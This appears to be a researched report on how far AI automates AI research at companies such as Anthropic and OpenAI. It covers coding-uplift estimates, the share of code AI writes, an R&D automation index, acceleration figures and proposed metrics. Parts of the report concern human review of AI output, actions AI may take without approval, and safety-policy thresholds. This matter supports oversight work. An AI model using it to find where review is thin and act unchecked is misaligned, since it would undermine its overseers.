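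Kwa puts the average in METR's own survey of engineers and researchers at around 2. METR asked about the value of people's work as well as their speed. An engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week is about 40 times faster, but if nobody would have spent a week on the dashboard, it is worth much less than a week of the engineer's time. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI R&D, though respondents find it harder to estimate. METR checked whether people's answers were consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be too high.

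The highest estimates come from Anthropic in October 2026, when staff with access to its most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a 12-fold uplift is close to the 20-fold uplift that Kokotajlo expects when the automated coder arrives. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought.

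### What does eight times as much code imply?

Kwa's July 2026 note starts from how much code Anthropic's staff merge, so it doesn't depend on how productive they feel. His simplest model estimates that an eightfold increase in code corresponds to a researcher uplift of √8, or about 2.8. In this model, researchers still spend half their time coding, so they produce eight times as much code per hour.

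Kwa then varies how easily code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster, so they would have needed a very large speed-up to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up would have been enough.

| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
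|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimate of researcher uplift hardly changes, which is why Kwa trusts it. But the estimated speed-up in coding ranges from 4.8 to 23. The low end is only a quarter of the level that Kokotajlo associates with the automated coder, and the high end is already above it. The amount of code is therefore fairly good evidence about researcher uplift but poor evidence about how close AI is to the automated coder. Records of how much time Anthropic's staff spend on coding would help narrow the range.

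These figures also assume that AI speeds up all code equally. Kwa thinks it probably helps less with high-stakes code, where a mistake would be serious. In one version of his model, researchers used to divide their coding time equally between high-stakes and low-stakes code. AI makes them 23 times as fast at writing low-stakes code but only 2.8 times as fast at writing high-stakes code, which gives a researcher uplift of about 2.5. For the automated coder, the speed-up on high-stakes code matters more, because engineers would be hardest to replace there.

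AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers' changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI probably already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times that level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

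His central estimate is about 2.5, counting only the help researchers get from coding agents. If AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times as productive, the simplest model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

### A day's work on Codex

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied 41 OpenAI engineers who were core contributors to the public code of Codex, the company's programming agent. Three AI models read each accepted change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided those hours among the days the contributor had worked on the change, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

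In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained more than 24 hours of work by this measure. The share was 2% a year earlier and about 1% at the end of 2025. If the estimates are right, AI must have helped, because nobody could do that much work in a day without it.

The estimates are uncertain, however. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or chosen a different design. For example, a change that would take 30 hours to reproduce by hand might do a job that an engineer could have done in ten hours with a simpler design.

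On about three quarters of the other days, the merged work would have taken less than 12 hours without AI. With an uplift of 20, an eight-hour day would produce work that would take about 160 hours without AI. The contributors also reviewed code, planned, and attended meetings, so merged changes don't cover everything they did. Even so, it is hard to believe they were typically coding 20 times as fast as they could have without AI.

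### Why doesn't the share of code measure replacement?

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. This figure measures only who produced the text of the code, so it doesn't show that Claude had replaced four fifths of the engineers.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speed-up. AI could write most of a company's code while output barely rose, because engineers might spend the time they saved on instructing the AI and checking its work. The share also depends on whether the company counts short scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

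Anthropic's two published figures are hard to reconcile. If each person merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, each person writes the other 20%, which is 1.6 times as much as they used to write in total. It seems unlikely that people now write more by hand while also supervising Claude. Part of the 20% is probably AI-written code that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude, or the two figures count different things.

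Even a precise figure for the share of code AI writes wouldn't show what would happen if the engineers left. Suppose the share is 95% at two companies. At one, engineers write the other 5% because they enjoy it, and AI could do it almost as well. At the other, the 5% includes repairs to a training system that AI keeps breaking, and all work would stop within a week without those repairs. Only the first company could already have an automated coder. The share also can't rise much further once AI writes nearly all the code, however much AI improves.

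The Next Web also reports that human review now limits coding at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company could stop reviewing with little loss if reviewers find little wrong, but the code would soon deteriorate if they find serious faults as often as the open-source maintainers did in METR's study. A record of how many faults they find would therefore be much better evidence of how close Claude is to the automated coder milestone than the share of code it writes.

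Judging by the coding measures, AI was unlikely to have been an automated coder by mid-2026. To qualify with an uplift between 2 and 4, it would have had to maintain a quarter to half of a company's coding output without engineers, when engineers were still checking much of what it wrote. This conclusion is less certain for the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using in October, because the main evidence on their coding uplift is the Slack polls.

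### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. Campbell (2026) reported the figure as one of several measures of the pace of AI development. It comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing useful | everything |
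| 1 | occasional lookups, brainstorming or editing | the work, in the same way as before |
| 2 | speeds up or improves parts of the task | most of the work, and review all of AI's |
| 3 | large pieces of the task under close direction | make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | most of the task, from a general request | supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | the whole task | little or nothing |

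IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level.

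In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, where AI leads, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from where the boundaries between levels fall. If most tasks were already near the top of level 3, a modest improvement in AI or a slightly more generous judge would move many of them to level 4 at about the same time. The judge assessing Claude's contribution was also a version of Claude, and it may share Claude's misunderstandings of what people had to do. Anthropic could test this by asking staff to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

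The index describes how people and AI currently divide the work, so the 26% isn't the share of research that would continue without people. That share could be close to zero, because people still supervise and approve the work at level 4, and the research might collapse if they stopped. It could also be well above 26%, because AI might be able to do some level 4 tasks alone that the company wants a person to check.

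In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This is also weak evidence for parity, which concerns what AI could do without human researchers. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The claim is still compatible with a high uplift, because agents that need help can save researchers a lot of time.

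### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that AI's effect on its overall rate of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgement. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, because research also depends on computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, even researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

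In a public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

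METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the most recent figure, a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier trend. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, but METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

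The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about which method to use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also warns that the index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

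METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much AI contributed, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's estimates imply that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7, short of a doubling, but they are uncertain enough that the true factor could easily be above 2. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who works at METR but gives her own reading of the evidence, as saying she thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

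The estimate is a check on the Slack polls. If staff were really 12 times as productive, research would be almost four times as fast with the same compute, by Greenblatt's formula. A 1.7-fold acceleration corresponds to an uplift of about 2.6, or nearer 4 if the acceleration came only from better software, using Kwa's figures for how fast software and compute were growing. The full uplift could be a little higher because METR's baseline period already included some help from AI. But 12 is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate unless computing power limits research far more than the formula assumes, or the staff were thinking of the tasks on which AI helps them most.

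Doubling the pace of progress isn't the same as reaching either milestone. By the same formula, it requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. In Kwa's simplest model, achieving this through faster coding alone would take about 12 times as much code, somewhat less than the 20-fold uplift Kokotajlo expects once there is an automated coder. A company could therefore double its pace shortly before it had an automated coder, or much earlier if AI also helped with the rest of the research.

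If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, parity would require AI alone to maintain about 59% of the present pace, or somewhat less because staff already had some help from AI in the baseline period. ETV Bharat quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. An AI that can't do this is very unlikely to maintain half of a leading company's pace without human researchers. Anthropic had therefore almost certainly not reached parity in October 2026, although its researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

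Kwa warns against treating a speed-up of less than 2 as reassuring, because the threshold leaves out growth in computing power. If a company's compute grew eightfold over two years while its researchers became 3.5 times as productive, its research would go about five times as fast, but only a factor of two within that fivefold increase would count as the effect of AI.

### What could replace the lay-off test?

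Even if a company were willing to fire its staff as a test, it would also have to find out how the staff would manage without AI. A week without staff would be too short a test, since faults in the code or in the choice of experiments might take months to matter. Ordinary layoffs are not a good substitute, because companies usually make them to save money or change direction, and keep the engineers they most need.

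Researchers have therefore proposed measurements that a company could make while people and AI are still working together. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation. O\*NET describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but too broadly to be much help with AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

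Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the course of a research project. The category for running experiments and models, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping public-facing services reliable. The team split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. The list is most detailed where research taste matters, as in deciding whether to use a new training method on a larger scale. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 on the scale that Anthropic later adopted.

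A forecaster could estimate when the automated coder will arrive by following the ratings of only the coding tasks. The lowest ratings would matter most, because engineers will still be needed if AI can't do even one essential task. A task could still be rated 1 when the average is 4.5. To estimate when parity will arrive, the forecaster would have to follow the whole list, including the decisions about what to scale up. The ratings are subjective, and they don't measure speed, so an AI could reach level 5 on every task and still work more slowly than people.

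The list could also understate how close AI is to both milestones, because AI might never need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might make progress by methods quite unlike human research. In that case, a forecaster who waited for every rating to reach 5 could date both milestones too late.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects on safety and oversight. Several would also help to determine when the milestones are reached. The last two columns of the table are this report's interpretation of what each metric could contribute.

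| What the company would measure | Use for the automated coder | Use for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | direct comparison on coding projects | direct comparison on research projects |
| How researchers divide their time | narrows estimates of coding uplift | shows which research work people still do |
| Defects in AI's work at different levels of human oversight | shows how much the code depends on reviewers | shows whether AI's analyses can be trusted without review |
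| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as research priorities | little | shows whether AI chooses the direction of research |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | shows whether AI can change important code alone | shows whether AI can start or stop major training runs |
| How the company divides its computing power | tests whether AI coders fit within the 5% limit | shows how much is left for experiments |
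| Number and seniority of researchers | weak, since hiring has many causes | weak, for the same reason |

Comparing teams is the most useful of these because it measures AI alone and people alone, which both milestones compare. Chan and colleagues point out that it adds little cost where someone has already measured how human experts perform. Otherwise it is expensive. The results also depend on the people's skill and the organisers' choice of tasks. Short, well-defined tasks favour AI working alone, while long and ambiguous ones favour mixed teams.

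A company could make the comparison more realistic by using its own projects. It might have three teams spend two months on the same internal tool: engineers without AI, AI without engineers, and engineers with AI. If AI alone regularly beat engineers alone, that would be strong evidence that the automated coder was near. But METR's experience suggests that few engineers would agree to work without AI for two months, and those who did might be out of practice.

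A trial for parity would be harder to arrange. Each team would have to choose research questions as well as answer them, and a company would have to risk computing power on whatever the AI chose. It might take a year to learn which team had chosen well, and by then the AI would be out of date. Small trials would also leave out the largest training runs, where bad judgement does the most damage. The automated coder will therefore probably be easier to detect, whichever milestone comes first.

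Time records would be cheaper than either trial and would resolve much of the uncertainty in Kwa's calculation. But time-tracking software raises privacy concerns, and it can't easily distinguish coding from deciding what to try next when someone is watching an agent.

Outsiders may not see the results even when a company collects them. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from the METR assessment, saying it could help other developers go faster. It also promised to report within weeks on the speed of its own progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the more sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.
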